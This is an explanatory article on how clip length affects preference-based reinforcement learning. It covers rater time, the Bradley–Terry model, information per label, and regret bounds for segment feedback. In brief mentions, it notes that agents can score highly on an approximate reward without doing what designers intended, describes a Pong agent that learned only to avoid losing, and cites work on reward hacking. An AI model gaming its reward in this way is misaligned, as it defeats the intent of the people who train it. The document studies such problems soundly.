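# Clip length in preference-based reinforcement learning

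## How does an agent learn from comparisons of short clips?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program from comparisons. People called raters watch pairs of recordings of the program's behaviour and say which is better. A model fitted to their answers then scores the program's behaviour, and the program learns to increase those scores. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate or express as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Raters rarely watch a complete run. They usually see short clips, often one or two seconds long, and clip length affects what they can judge and what the program can learn from each answer.

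### The basic terms

A common test case is the cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and has to learn to run. The *agent* is the program that controls it. At each short time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation (here the positions and speeds of the robot's body and joints), and responds with an *action* (here the forces to apply at the joints). The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes this rule.

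A *reward* is a number attached to a single step. An *episode* is one complete run of the agent, from a starting state to the end of the task or a time limit, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. If the cheetah's reward at each step is the distance it moved forward during that step, its return is the total distance covered. A robot that throws itself forward and lands on its back gets large rewards for a moment and almost nothing afterwards, so a steady runner ends with a higher return. Reinforcement learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return. Many also discount later rewards slightly. Christiano and colleagues used a factor of 0.995 per step for their robots, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

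In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward as a formula. This is easy for a task like running but hard for one like scrambling an egg, and an agent may well score highly on an approximate formula without doing what its designer wanted. Preference-based methods replace the formula with a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each step a reward. The model is trained on *clips*, which are runs of consecutive steps cut from episodes. Research papers usually call a clip a segment or trajectory segment. Its length is the number of steps in it.

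### The training loop

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues has become standard. It starts with a randomly initialised policy, so the simulated cheetah mostly twitches at first. The system records what happens as the agent acts.

A program cuts pairs of clips from these recordings. To find informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most. This method was rough, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

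A rater then watches both clips and presses a key for the left one, the right one, a tie or "can't tell". For the cheetah, the one-line instruction was that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. In *S-EPOA*, a method for choosing pairs that people can tell apart, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) also gave raters of a similar cheetah a tie-breaker: if the speeds look alike, prefer the clip in which the robot travelled further. A choice is labelled (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a tie (0.5, 0.5). Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that a rater could not judge.

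Next, the system adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using the predicted rewards in place of hand-written ones. The improved policy's behaviour provides new clips, and the cycle repeats. In the 2017 system, the three processes (acting and training, collecting labels, and fitting the reward model) ran at the same time and passed their results to one another.

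The cycle has to continue because the reward model is only reliable for the kinds of behaviour that raters have compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same volley went on indefinitely. When labels were collected throughout training, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. One of the researchers labelled the simulated cheetah task, and contractors who did not know the algorithm provided most of the other labels. The team also ran the experiments with *synthetic labels*, preferences that a program computes from a known reward function. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged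 robot, where they did better.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) changes the loop to save labels. Its agent first explores without a rater, rewarded only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, because clips of a random policy show nothing coherent and are hard to judge. PEBBLE also recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward model. Algorithms that learn from stored steps need far fewer new ones, but the stored rewards would otherwise go out of date whenever the reward model changed.

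### From a choice to a reward

A rater gives one answer about a whole clip, while the agent needs a reward for every step. A *preference model* bridges the gap: it is an assumed rule that links what is in two clips to the probability that a rater prefers one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write r̂(s, a) for the predicted reward of taking action a in state s, and let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. Such a sum is the clip's *partial return*. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

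$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i).$$

The probability that the first clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. It is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first sum rises further above the second. Chess ratings work the same way, because the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

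Suppose two clips of the cheetah are each three steps long. The reward model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 to the steps of the first clip, and 0.3, 0 and 0.1 to those of the second. The partial returns are 0.8 and 0.4, a difference of 0.4, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or only about 0.60. If the difference were 4, the probability would be about 0.98.

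The fitting procedure compares such predictions with the labels through the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where (μ₁, μ₂) is the label. If the rater does choose the first clip, the pair adds −log 0.60, about 0.51, to the loss. If the rater chooses the second, it adds 0.91, so the surprising answer costs more. Minimising this sum is the same as finding the reward function under which the observed answers are most probable.

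The derivative of the loss gives the effect of a single label on the predicted rewards. When the first clip wins, the label pushes the predicted reward of each of its steps up with the same force, 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and pushes that of each step in the losing clip down equally hard. The step worth 0.5 gets the same push as the step worth 0.1, because the label doesn't identify the moment that decided the rater's choice. Working out which steps deserve credit is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the reward model can solve it only by combining many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

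The labels also don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Adding 1 to every step in the example changes the sums to 3.8 and 3.4 but leaves the probability at 0.60. This holds whenever the two clips have the same length, as they usually do. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. They also corrected for careless answers. The plain formula gives a mistake almost no probability when one clip is far better, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the example's 0.60 to 0.59 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95.

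This method assumes that raters respond only to the sum of rewards inside the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this assumption flawed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The method is practical because rewards add up across steps, so the same function can score a clip of 3 steps, a clip of 50 or an entire episode. Raters can therefore judge short clips while the agent learns to maximize reward over the long run.

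### From whole trajectories to clips

The earliest systems of this kind compared complete runs instead of clips. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind, because an expert can recognise when a swarm behaves well but cannot say what reward each robot should receive. Their robot carried out a policy from start to finish, and the expert ranked the whole run, or trajectory, against earlier ones. The program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into several hundred kinds, measured the share of the run that each kind took up, and estimated the run's quality as a weighted sum of those shares.

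In one experiment, a robot had to cross a maze in runs of 2,000 steps. A simulated expert ranked the runs by how close the robot came to the goal and how soon it got there. The robot reached the goal after the expert had ranked 39 runs on average, compared with 140 for a search that consulted the expert about every candidate.

The next year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept whole trajectories but reduced the number of questions. Each new run was compared only with the best one so far, and the program chose runs for which it expected the comparison to be most useful. One test was a standard problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, with runs of up to 1,000 steps. About 15 comparisons were enough to catch up with a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. These preferences were also synthetic. Near the end, both papers suggest that what an expert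 likes or dislikes about a run may be only a fragment of it.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. They observed that the 2011 method needed long runs because a short one gives a poor estimate of how an agent divides its time among states. They set the length to 10 steps for three of their four tasks, although the caption to their results gives 20 for one of these, balancing a pole on a cart. In the fourth task, keeping a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps, a query lasted 300 steps, which was only a few seconds of riding because the simulator used very fine time steps.

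Wilson and colleagues argued that pairs of short runs are intuitive and manageable for experts, but an automated expert gave all the answers, so they did not test this on people. They modelled preferences by measuring how far each run strayed from what an unknown target policy would have done from the same start, rather than by summing rewards.

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) wrote that long demonstrations, including their own, make ranking errors more likely. They added that short demonstrations are easier on the expert, but only if someone knows which starting states are worth inspecting and if people can compare pieces of behaviour out of context.

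Christiano and colleagues dropped the requirement that both clips in a pair begin in the same state. They cut clips from whatever the agent was doing, so the starting states generally differ. They conceded that this makes a rater's choice harder to interpret. For example, a cheetah already at full speed when the clip starts has an advantage over one still getting to its feet. But their method needs no control over the simulator's starting point, and it works with neural networks on tasks far more complex than the earlier ones. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times the human effort.

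### Clip lengths in use

Clips that last the same number of seconds can contain different numbers of steps. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, 1.5 seconds came to 15 steps in one simulator and 60 in another. The rater's experience depends on the clip's length in seconds, but the Bradley–Terry formula sums over its steps. The figure for PEBBLE below is the one Mu and colleagues list for their reimplementation, which kept the original settings.

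| Work | Task | Steps per clip | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Swinging robot, car in a valley | 10 | not given |
| Wilson and colleagues | Bicycle | 300 | "a few" |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 15–60 | 1.5 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari video games | 25 | 1.7 |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Simulated robots | 50 | not given |
| Knox and colleagues | Grid world | 3 | not applicable |
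| Mu and colleagues (S-EPOA) | Simulated robots, human labels | 50 | 1.5 |

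## Why not show raters whole episodes?

The main reason is that raters have limited time. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, and no rater can watch more than a small part of it. Short clips let a rater answer more questions per hour, although each answer covers less behaviour. The original evidence that this trade-off is worthwhile comes from Christiano and colleagues.

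### What the 2017 study found about length

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per question on average, so a training run needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contained at most 275,000 of those steps, about half of one per cent.

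Human time was expensive even with clips this short. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. In earlier systems, where raters compared whole runs, each answer had taken more than ten times as long.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, so doubling a clip's length makes its label more useful, but less than twice as useful. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, but with longer clips, the time to answer grew roughly in line with the clip's length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length at which answer time grew this way.

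Their rule follows from the two findings. When raters spend most of their time getting oriented, a slightly longer clip adds almost no rating time and produces a better label, so lengthening the clip is worthwhile. Once rating time grows in proportion to length, doubling the clip doubles the time but less than doubles the benefit, so two short clips are more useful than one long one. The best length is therefore near the point where rating time starts to grow in proportion to length.

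The published evidence for the rule is thin. Christiano and colleagues described the pattern in a few sentences. They published no timings for different clip lengths and no plots of the agent's performance or raters' errors against clip length, so their results don't show whether clips of 3 or 10 seconds would have worked as well.

### A simple model of a rater's hour

A small calculation shows how much the length of a recording can matter. Suppose that comparing two recordings, each lasting *d* seconds, takes a rater

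$$T(d) = c + v\,d$$

seconds. Here *c* is the fixed time for getting oriented and pressing a key, and *v* is the time spent per second of recording. The 2017 study gives neither number, so the values here are invented: *c* = 2.5 and *v* = 1, as if the rater watched both recordings once, side by side. A pair of 1.5-second clips then takes 4 seconds, in the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues reported.

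Episodes in simulated robotics are commonly limited to 1,000 steps. The 2017 robot clips each had 15 to 60 steps in 1.5 seconds, or 10 to 40 steps per second. At those rates, a 1,000-step episode lasts 25 to 100 seconds.

| Each recording | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Share of time spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | about 2.5 s | about 1,400 | almost none |
| 1.5-second clip | 4 s | 900 | 38% |
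| 5-second clip | 7.5 s | 480 | 67% |
| 1,000 steps at 40 per second | 27.5 s | 131 | 91% |
| 1,000 steps at 10 per second | 102.5 s | 35 | 98% |

With these numbers, a whole-episode answer is worth the rater's time only if it teaches the reward model as much as 7 to 26 clip answers do. Collecting 700 answers would take 47 minutes with clips and between 5 and 20 hours with episodes. The gap widens if raters watch the two recordings one after the other. With *c* = 1 and *v* = 2, a pair of clips still takes 4 seconds, but a rater gets through only 18 to 71 pairs of episodes an hour. Playing the recordings faster or letting raters answer before the end would narrow the gap.

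The best length also depends on how quickly a label's value grows with the clip. Suppose, again only for illustration, that value grows with the square root of length, so that a label on a clip four times as long is twice as valuable. The value gained per hour is proportional to √*d* / (*c* + *v d*), which is highest when *d* = *c*/*v*, the length at which raters spend as much time watching as getting oriented. With *c* = 2.5 and *v* = 1, the best clip lasts 2.5 seconds. A 1.5-second clip achieves 97% of the maximum value per hour, a 25-second episode 57% and a 100-second episode 31%.

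The case for clips of a second or two depends on both parts of the 2017 finding, that raters spend a fixed amount of time getting oriented for each question and that longer clips bring diminishing returns. If a label's value grew in direct proportion to clip length, whole episodes would be best, because they waste the least time on orientation. Single frames would be best if the value did not grow with length at all.

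Showing whole episodes can still be practical when a task needs few answers. Akrour and colleagues concluded in 2012 that a couple of dozen yes-or-no answers could be enough. With the first set of invented numbers, 24 comparisons of 100-second runs would take about 41 minutes. But their tasks were much simpler than Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, which took hundreds of answers.

### Why single frames are a poor bargain

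Shorter clips take raters less time to judge, but agents did much worse when Christiano and colleagues cut the clips from their normal length to a single frame. This test was an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it matters. The researchers trained agents on the simulated robotics tasks with 700 synthetic labels and averaged the results over five runs. They concluded that single frames would require significantly more comparisons to give the same results as normal clips. The test left out the Atari games because the reward model for those games takes several consecutive frames as input.

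Longer clips may help partly because each comparison covers more steps. 700 comparisons cover 1,400 steps with one-step clips, but between 21,000 and 84,000 with clips of 15 to 60 steps. Neighbouring steps are often alike, so these figures overstate the gain, but the reward model is still trained on a much wider range of behaviour.

Because the labels were synthetic, the ablation probably understates the problem for people. A program can read the cheetah's exact speed from a single state, whereas a person looking at a still image can't see how fast it is moving. In many games points are also rare, so two single frames would often tie with a reward of zero each. Christiano and colleagues noted that, because they compared clips, ties never made up a large majority of their synthetic Atari labels.

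The ablation matched clips and single frames by number of labels, not by human time. Christiano and colleagues reported that people compared short clips nearly as fast as individual states, so matching by time would probably not let single frames make up the difference. The similar speeds fit the cost model, in which replacing a 1.5-second clip with a single frame saves only the 1.5 seconds of watching.

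*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of human feedback for teaching a program to drive a simulated racing car. Marking a single step as good, neutral or unsafe took a person 1.66 seconds on average, while choosing between two clips took 7.09 seconds. In about an hour, a person could therefore give some 2,200 step labels or 500 preferences. With more than 20 minutes of feedback, preferences led to considerably better driving than step labels given over the same amount of time, but they had no clear effect on how often the car strayed onto the grass.

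This supports clips over single steps, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because the task also differed. Raters judged a single step in one version and chose between two clips in the other. The researchers did not vary clip length. The timings come mainly from one person, although a second averaged a similar 6.39 seconds per pair.

The time gap is also much wider than one would expect from the 2017 remark. One likely reason is that the step labels came in runs of 49 from the same stretch of driving, so the rater had to understand the scene only once per run but had to start over with each new pair of clips.

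### What later papers add

The best clip length was still an open question four years after the original study. In their 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues warned that comparing two recordings might take more time or mental effort than judging single actions. They added that shorter clips give finer feedback but require more frequent questions. They suggested letting raters adjust the length or having the learning program adapt it.

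Many researchers have instead kept roughly the 2017 length. *CLARIFY* (2025), which deals with pairs that are hard to tell apart, used human comparisons of 1.5-second clips (50 steps). *STAIR* (2025), which deals with clips from different stages of a task, used human comparisons of clips lasting about 1 second (20 steps). In both cases the researchers labelled the clips themselves. They knew the tasks well and probably needed less time than a newcomer to work out what was happening in a clip.

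Apart from the driving study's timings, the papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeat the argument about human effort without testing it. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-length clips on the grounds that reliable preferences are hard to obtain over long trajectories, but its labels come from an automated rater with access to measures such as the true reward. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) argues that short clips are often easier to judge and that a person would struggle to compare drives lasting hours. It supports its choice of clip length with a mathematical bound and simulations, and it also uses synthetic labels for the robotics tasks.

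Simulations like these also need a proxy for human effort, and the choice of proxy can favour one clip length over another. Assmus and colleagues kept the total number of steps shown to the rater constant, which leaves out orientation time. With the first set of invented numbers above, comparing two 100-second episodes takes 102.5 seconds, but comparing the same footage in pairs of 1.5-second clips takes about 267 seconds because the rater has to get oriented 67 times. Counting steps therefore understates the effort short clips take. Counting labels instead favours long clips, because an answer about a long clip counts the same as one about a short clip. The 2017 ablation counted labels, as did a test of three clip lengths in *LEMUR* (2026), a method for tasks with several objectives.

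Some recent papers also give reasons unrelated to time. An appendix to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) lists easier credit assignment as an advantage of short clips, because when a label covers fewer steps, fewer steps could explain it. The researchers still used full trajectories with simulated labels, which they considered a more principled way to imitate human feedback.

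*SPLASH!* (2025) also uses full trajectories, for long tasks such as capture the flag. It argues that two short excerpts may show different parts of the task, so comparing them makes little sense. An automatic rule ranks the trajectories, so longer ones take up no human time.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight participants rate individual clips on a scale instead of comparing pairs. In one task, episodes of a one-legged hopping robot could last 1,000 steps, but the clips were limited to 200. The paper explains that the usual 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour properly, while much longer clips tend to be harder for reward-learning methods. The upper limit therefore came from the learning method rather than the raters' time. The paper reports no comparison of clip lengths. In the other task, a robot arm had to reach a target within 50 steps, so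 participants watched whole episodes.

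## How much can one label teach about a longer clip?

Christiano and colleagues found that a label on a longer clip is more useful, but not in proportion to the clip's length. The Bradley–Terry model can produce this pattern even if raters never tire or press the wrong key. Over a longer clip, a small but steady difference in quality adds up until it is easy to see. But the rater still gives only one binary answer, which the reward model has to spread across more steps. And when the two partial returns are far apart, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so the better clip wins almost every time and the answer gives little information about how much better it is.

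### A steady edge

Suppose that one way of running earns the cheetah 0.1 more reward than another at every step. Call this difference the edge, δ. Two clips of *L* steps then differ by δ*L* in partial return, and the better clip wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta L}}.$$

This is 0.525 for one-step clips, 0.924 for 25 steps and 0.99995 for 100.

Statisticians use *Fisher information* to measure how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number. If each of *n* labels carries information *I*, the typical error of a good estimate is about 1/√(*nI*) when *n* is large. For one label and an unknown edge,

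$$I(\delta) = L^2\, p(1-p).$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the information about the difference between the two sums. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that it is largest when the rater is equally likely to choose either clip. The factor *L*² appears because the edge is the difference between the sums divided by *L*, so an error of 1 in the difference becomes an error of 1/*L* in the edge.

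| Clip length (steps) | Better clip wins | Information per label | Information per step of clip length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0.818 | 34 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 0.924 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 17 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |

When one clip's reward is higher by 0.1 per step, one label on a pair of 25-step clips gives as much information about that gap as about 176 labels on pairs of single steps, or 97 labels on pairs of 100-step clips. At 100 steps, the worse clip wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Until it wins one, you can't tell from the labels whether the gap per step is 0.1, 0.2 or 1.

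Information per label peaks near 24 steps, and information per step watched peaks near 15. Clips shorter than 15 steps or longer than 24 are worse on both measures. In the earlier model of a rater's hour, the best length lies between these two values. It is close to 15 if raters spend nearly all their time watching and close to 24 if they spend nearly all of it getting oriented. The diminishing returns that Christiano and colleagues reported also appear only within this range in this example.

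These lengths depend on the edge, which nobody knows in advance. The peaks occur where the partial returns differ by about 2.4 and 1.5, so the better clip wins 92% and 82% of the time, respectively. With an edge of 0.01, the peaks would move to about 240 and 154 steps, and with an edge of 1, to about two steps. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the peak per label drops to about 20 steps, because a win for the worse clip could be a random answer.

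The same numbers appear in the design of other experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) discusses dose-response tests, such as counting how many beetles die at each dose. The design that fits a logistic curve most precisely uses two doses, with response probabilities of 17.6% and 82.4%. *A note on locally optimal designs for generalized linear models* (2019) uses the equation for the peak at 2.4 to find the best settings for an experiment with two factors.

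### Which clip is better, and by how much

The flat part of the curve makes it hard to learn the size of the edge, but not its direction. Xing calculates how strongly one label distinguishes an edge of δ from an edge of −δ. Applied to clips of *L* steps, the expected evidence is

$$\delta L \tanh\!\left(\frac{\delta L}{2}\right),$$

which is 0.005 for one step, 2.1 for 25 steps and 10 for 100. It keeps growing with length. One answer about a pair of 100-step clips practically settles which way of running is better, while a majority vote over single-step comparisons would need about 1,100 answers to be right 95% of the time. In the same spirit, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) concludes that a reward with a large margin between the options is easier to learn.

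Knowing which gait is better is enough if the agent only has to choose between the two, but not if it has to weigh the faster gait's advantage against something else. Suppose the faster gait also causes one extra fall every 100 steps, and each fall reduces reward by 5 units. An edge of 0.1 per step gains 10 units over 100 steps, which outweighs the fall, but an edge of 0.02 gains only 2. Labels on long, uneventful clips would favour the faster gait in both cases, so they could not show whether it is worth the extra fall.

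An uncertain outcome does not guarantee an informative label either. In the one-step comparisons above, the rater's answer is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, yet it carries very little information about the edge. Xing proves that in the extreme case, a label is completely random and carries no information about the reward. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), on choosing comparisons for training language models, therefore aims for a set of comparisons that covers varied material and has nontrivial outcomes.

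### When the difference changes sign

Two real clips rarely differ by the same amount at every step. One cheetah may be faster for half a second and then stumble. Suppose instead that each step favours one clip or the other by 0.1, at random. Most of these differences cancel, and after *L* steps the leading clip is typically ahead by about 0.1√*L*. For 100-step clips, this is a difference of 1, and the leading clip is preferred 73% of the time.

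If we now want to estimate the size of these step-by-step differences, the information in a label is *N*² *p*(1 − *p*), where *N* is the net number of steps by which one clip leads. A typical 25-step pair, with *N* = 5, gives about 6. A typical 100-step pair, with *N* = 10, gives about 20, compared with 0.45 when the edge was steady. The information now grows almost in proportion to clip length, and a typical lead does not reach 24 steps until the clips are nearly 600 steps long.

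Cancellation delays the flattening, but it also hides what happened inside the clip. Suppose one clip earns more reward than the other on 50 steps and less, by the same amount, on the other 50. The sums are then equal, and the model predicts that each clip is equally likely to be preferred, however large that amount is. The label therefore carries no information about the size of the differences.

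### Sharing one answer among many steps

The same problem affects credit assignment. Suppose that the cheetah's steps come in three kinds: running, stumbling and lying on its back. The first clip has 20 running steps and 5 stumbling ones. The second has 10 running, 5 stumbling and 10 lying. The difference between their partial returns is

$$10\,(r_{\text{run}} - r_{\text{lie}}),$$

because the stumbles cancel. Raters could judge this pair a thousand times without revealing anything about the reward for stumbling. To place all three kinds of step on one scale, the reward model needs at least one more comparison with a different mixture.

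Longer clips are less likely to differ in their mix of behaviors, because long clips from the same policy tend to contain similar shares of everything. Comparing them then tests much the same combination of rewards each time. A two-step clip may consist entirely of running or entirely of lying down, so short clips make it easier to separate the kinds of step, although each label covers fewer steps.

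If a rater rejects a 50-step clip because of a two-step stumble, each of the other 48 steps gets as much blame as the two in the stumble. A neural network helps by treating similar steps alike, but it can still assign blame to something that merely tends to accompany a stumble.

### Binary answers about parts of an episode

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analyze mathematically how dividing an episode into shorter clips affects learning. Their model divides an episode of *H* steps into *m* equal clips, each *H*/*m* steps long, and the agent receives feedback on every clip. Binary feedback is a thumbs up with probability equal to the logistic function of the clip's partial return, and otherwise a thumbs down. Summed feedback is the partial return plus random noise. The reward for each step lies between −*r*max and *r*max.

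The researchers measure performance by *cumulative regret*, which is how much less total return an algorithm gets while learning than the best policy would have got. Their algorithm for binary feedback first finds the rewards that best fit all the answers so far. It then adds random noise to these estimates, with more noise where they are uncertain, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. The noise makes the agent try behaviour whose rewards are uncertain.

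Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on this algorithm's regret. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic terms, and contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

The factor comes from the flat part of the logistic curve. The largest partial return a clip can have is *x* = *H r*max/*m*, where the curve's slope is 1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ), or roughly e⁻ˣ when *x* is large. This slope equals *p*(1 − *p*), the information that one answer gives about the clip's sum. Error is inversely proportional to the square root of information, so it grows by a factor of about e^(x/2), the expression above. Doubling the number of clips, *m*, halves the exponent.

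A lower bound shows that no cleverer algorithm can avoid this cost on every task. For some tasks, any algorithm's regret over *K* episodes must be at least proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c_0\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,m K},$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions and *c*₀ can be any constant between 0 and ½. The exponent therefore nearly matches the upper bound when *c*₀ is small.

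The proof uses a task in which only the first action affects the reward. The best action leads to a state that gives a reward of *r*max at every later step, and the others lead to a state that gives slightly less. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the reward per step is 0.5 in the better state and 0.49 in the worse one. If the rater judges whole episodes, the total rewards are about 50 and 49, and the probability of a thumbs down is below 10⁻²¹ for both. If the rater judges single steps, the probabilities of a thumbs up are 0.622 and 0.620, a difference that can be detected with enough answers.

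### The experiment with 100-step episodes

Du and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial task with nine states and five actions. Good states gave a reward of 0.5 per step, and bad states gave −0.5. The best action led to a good state 90% of the time, and each other action did so 10% of the time. The researchers divided each 100-step episode into between 1 and 100 clips. A program generated the feedback from the true rewards. Each of the 20 runs lasted 30,000 episodes.

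With *H* = 100 and *r*max = 0.5, the factor in the upper bound is exp(25/*m*). The researchers leave out *r*max when they discuss the results, so the exponents they give there are twice as large.

| Clips per episode | Steps per clip | Largest partial return | exp(25/*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 72 billion |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 268,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
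| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Regret fell rapidly as the number of clips per episode rose, and was far higher with one clip than with 20. The pattern was the same whether the algorithm knew in advance how actions change the state or had to learn it.

However, the numbers in the table are not predictions of regret. An agent in this task can lose at most 100 units of return per episode, or 3 million over the whole run, so its regret cannot grow by a factor of billions. For whole-episode feedback in a task of this size, the lower bound also applies only after more than 10²¹ episodes.

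The algorithm may account for part of the rise. It sets its exploration noise as if clips fell on the flattest part of the curve that their length allows, so the noise fades more slowly with long clips, even if most of them have moderate sums. The experiment does not separate the effect of this worst-case assumption from the effect of the lack of information in the labels.

The theory also does not imply that the shortest clips are always best, because the lower bound contains √*m*, which rises as the cuts become finer. If *c*₀ is negligible, the part that depends on *m* is √*m* · exp(25/*m*) in this experiment. It is smallest at 50 clips of two steps and about 10% larger at 100 clips of one step. A very short clip has a small sum, and the randomness of the answer is large by comparison. One-step clips taught less per step watched than 15-step clips in the steady-edge example for the same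 reason.

### Why summed feedback is different

With summed feedback, the number of clips, *m*, hardly affects regret. Du and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret that both grow with √(*HK*), and *m* appears only inside a logarithm in the upper bound. They tested this on an even smaller task, with three states and 1,000 episodes, because the algorithm is slow to run. As the number of clips increased, regret stayed almost level at first and then fell slightly.

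To see why, suppose the noise at each step is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. A single report on 100 steps then has a standard deviation of 10. If each step gets its own report, each report is more precise, but their sum still has a standard deviation of 10. The agent is trying to find the policy with the highest expected return, so it needs accurate totals for whole episodes, and shorter clips don't make those totals more accurate. They do show more clearly where the reward came from, but each report also covers less of the episode, and in the analysis these two effects cancel.

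The exponential penalty for long clips therefore comes from reducing the sum to a yes-or-no answer. Reporting the sum separates a clip that totals 50 from one that totals 49, but a thumbs up looks the same for both. Raters who compare clips give binary answers, so the binary results are more relevant to preference-based learning.

### Larger state spaces and unequal cuts

Du and colleagues' model needs a separate reward for every combination of state and action, which is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as speed or height, so the agent only has to learn *d* weights. They make a similar assumption about how actions change the state.

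The main results still hold. With binary feedback, the upper bound again contains exp(*H r*max/2*m*), and a new lower bound has the same exponent if *r*max is at least ½ and there are enough episodes. With summed feedback, regret grows in proportion to *d*√(*HK*) and again depends only logarithmically on the number of clips.

Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode once it has seen the agent's behaviour, but before it receives any answers. In their regret bound, a clip of length ℓ contributes

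$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}.$$

This quantity grows faster and faster with clip length, so one long clip adds more to the total than several short ones remove. With *r*max = 0.5, cutting 24 steps into four clips of 6 gives a total of 89, while cutting them into three clips of 3 and one of 15 gives 1,830. The bound grows with the square root of this total, so for a fixed number of clips, equal lengths minimise it.

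This result depends on the method of proof. The standard argument that Liu and colleagues use reduces the content of the clips to a logarithmic term, so it could hardly show a benefit from cutting at meaningful moments, such as the start of a stumble. They leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could find one. In their simulations, with four or six clips per episode, clips of equal length gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. Those simulations used the same pattern of cuts in every episode, so they did not test cuts chosen according to the agent's behaviour.

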